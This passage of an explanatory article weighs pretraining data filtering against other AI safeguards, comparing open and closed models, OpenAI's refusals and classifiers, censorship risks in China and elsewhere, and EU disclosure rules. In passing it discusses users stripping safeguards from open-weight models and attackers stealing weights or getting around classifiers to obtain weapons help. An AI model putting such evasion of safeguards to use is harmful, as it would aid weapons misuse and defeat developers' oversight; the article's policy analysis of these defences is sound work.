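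The value of a filter also depends on what other models can do. Reflection rates Beam's effect on four kinds of serious risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase in danger relative to comparable open models. By that standard, removing knowledge that rival open models already have would bring little benefit. But if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to filter first. Tse and colleagues accept that a risk assessment can include comparisons with existing models, but they warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

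For closed models, OpenAI has put most of its confidence in safeguards applied after pretraining. The GPT-4o card says that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining because data filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". OpenAI treats filtering as an additional layer. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's protection against cyber abuse as a combination of refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of misuse.

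Developers can use these methods to treat users differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Filtering alone cannot vary a model's behavior by user, although removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues could. A company could also train its public model on filtered text, then teach the removed material to a second copy for approved scientists.

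An invented example shows why the same filter can be worth more in an open model. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to get weapons advice from each of two models. The closed model's other safeguards stop 95% of them. The open model's users have removed its safeguards, so none are stopped. If filtering makes half of the remaining attempts fail, it has the following effect:

| | Attempts that pass the other safeguards | Attempts that filtering then stops |
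|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 50 | 25 |
| Open model | 1,000 | 500 |

If both models lose the same amount of useful biology knowledge, the filter prevents 20 times as much misuse in the open model. The difference could be even larger, because people who get past a closed model's safeguards may be unusually skilled and could supply the missing information themselves.

Filtering can still be useful for closed models. Attackers might steal the weights or find a way around the classifiers, and a model that lacks the knowledge would then help them less. Deciding how much to remove is harder. A narrow filter may leave enough related science for a capable model to work out the rest, while a broad one would make the model less useful to biologists and chemists. Tse and colleagues say that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, but the experiments did find losses on related tasks,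 which matter to scientists in neighbouring fields.

OpenAI first used its training-data filters on a closed model, where they were one of several safeguards. It then reused them for gpt-oss, an open release whose users could remove the other safeguards. Filters that are adequate as an extra precaution may be too weak as a main defence, and OpenAI's published description is too brief to show whether the company made them stricter for gpt-oss.

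### Who decides what is harmful

Ball and Hackemann object that methods for aligning models can serve any purpose. A filter that removes weapons knowledge can also remove the history of a massacre, and whoever defines "harmful" decides what it removes. They worry mainly about governments, which can impose definitions by law, and the companies that train the models.

They rank pretraining filtering as the hardest method to misuse because it requires access to the training pipeline, great expertise and very large amounts of computing. By comparison, a hidden instruction telling a finished chatbot to avoid a subject takes almost no resources. But filtering also changes a model most deeply, because anyone reversing it has to supply the missing facts again. That makes it attractive for removing weapons knowledge, and would make it attractive to a censor for the same reason.

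China provides the clearest evidence that this concern is practical. Rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building lists of forbidden keywords. They also describe a "mainstream values corpus" from the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. After pretraining, companies reportedly have to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

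Developers face pressure elsewhere too. Ball and Hackemann point to the Trump administration's efforts to make American companies change their models, and to Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. These examples mostly concern changes after pretraining, so they are better evidence for the general warning than for a specific worry about data filters.

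Even unfiltered web data reflects other people's censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available text. A model trained on everything available would inherit that bias, and its developer might have to add or reweight text to correct it.

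Ball and Hackemann still want researchers to work on alignment, which they consider necessary to prevent serious harm. They recommend competition between different models, better audits, public education and more reflection by researchers. They count as misuse only cases that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users. A narrow filter for instructions on making pathogens more dangerous would probably not count. Filters for hate speech or misinformation are more contentious, because societies disagree about what belongs in those categories. Toxicity filters remove much harmless writing by and about minorities, even when developers have no political motive.

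Bengio and colleagues want researchers to develop shared filters for weapons-related text and child abuse material. These could spare smaller developers the work of building their own, and would make models easier to compare. But shared filters would also spread one group's definition of harm, and its mistakes, to many models. Publishing the filtered categories and the share of text removed from each would help outsiders tell a weapons filter from a political one, and independent auditors could check samples too dangerous to publish.

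### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template mainly covers where the data came from. Developers also describe in general terms how they removed material that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse images. Much of the text that a biology filter targets is legal, including published research on viruses, so a developer can complete this part without describing such a filter in detail.

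In its summary for Astra, for example, OpenAI mentions safety filtering and explains that it tries to respect website owners' requests not to use their material, including instructions to its crawler in a site's robots.txt file. This is useful to copyright holders, but researchers can't tell from it how much virology material the company removed.

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models applies to those that pose systemic risks, broadly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it commit to appropriate safety measures. The chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example, alongside measures such as screening a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can comply without using a pretraining filter. Signatories describe their safeguards in reports to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish those reports in full, so regulators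 may receive details about a filter that independent researchers never see.
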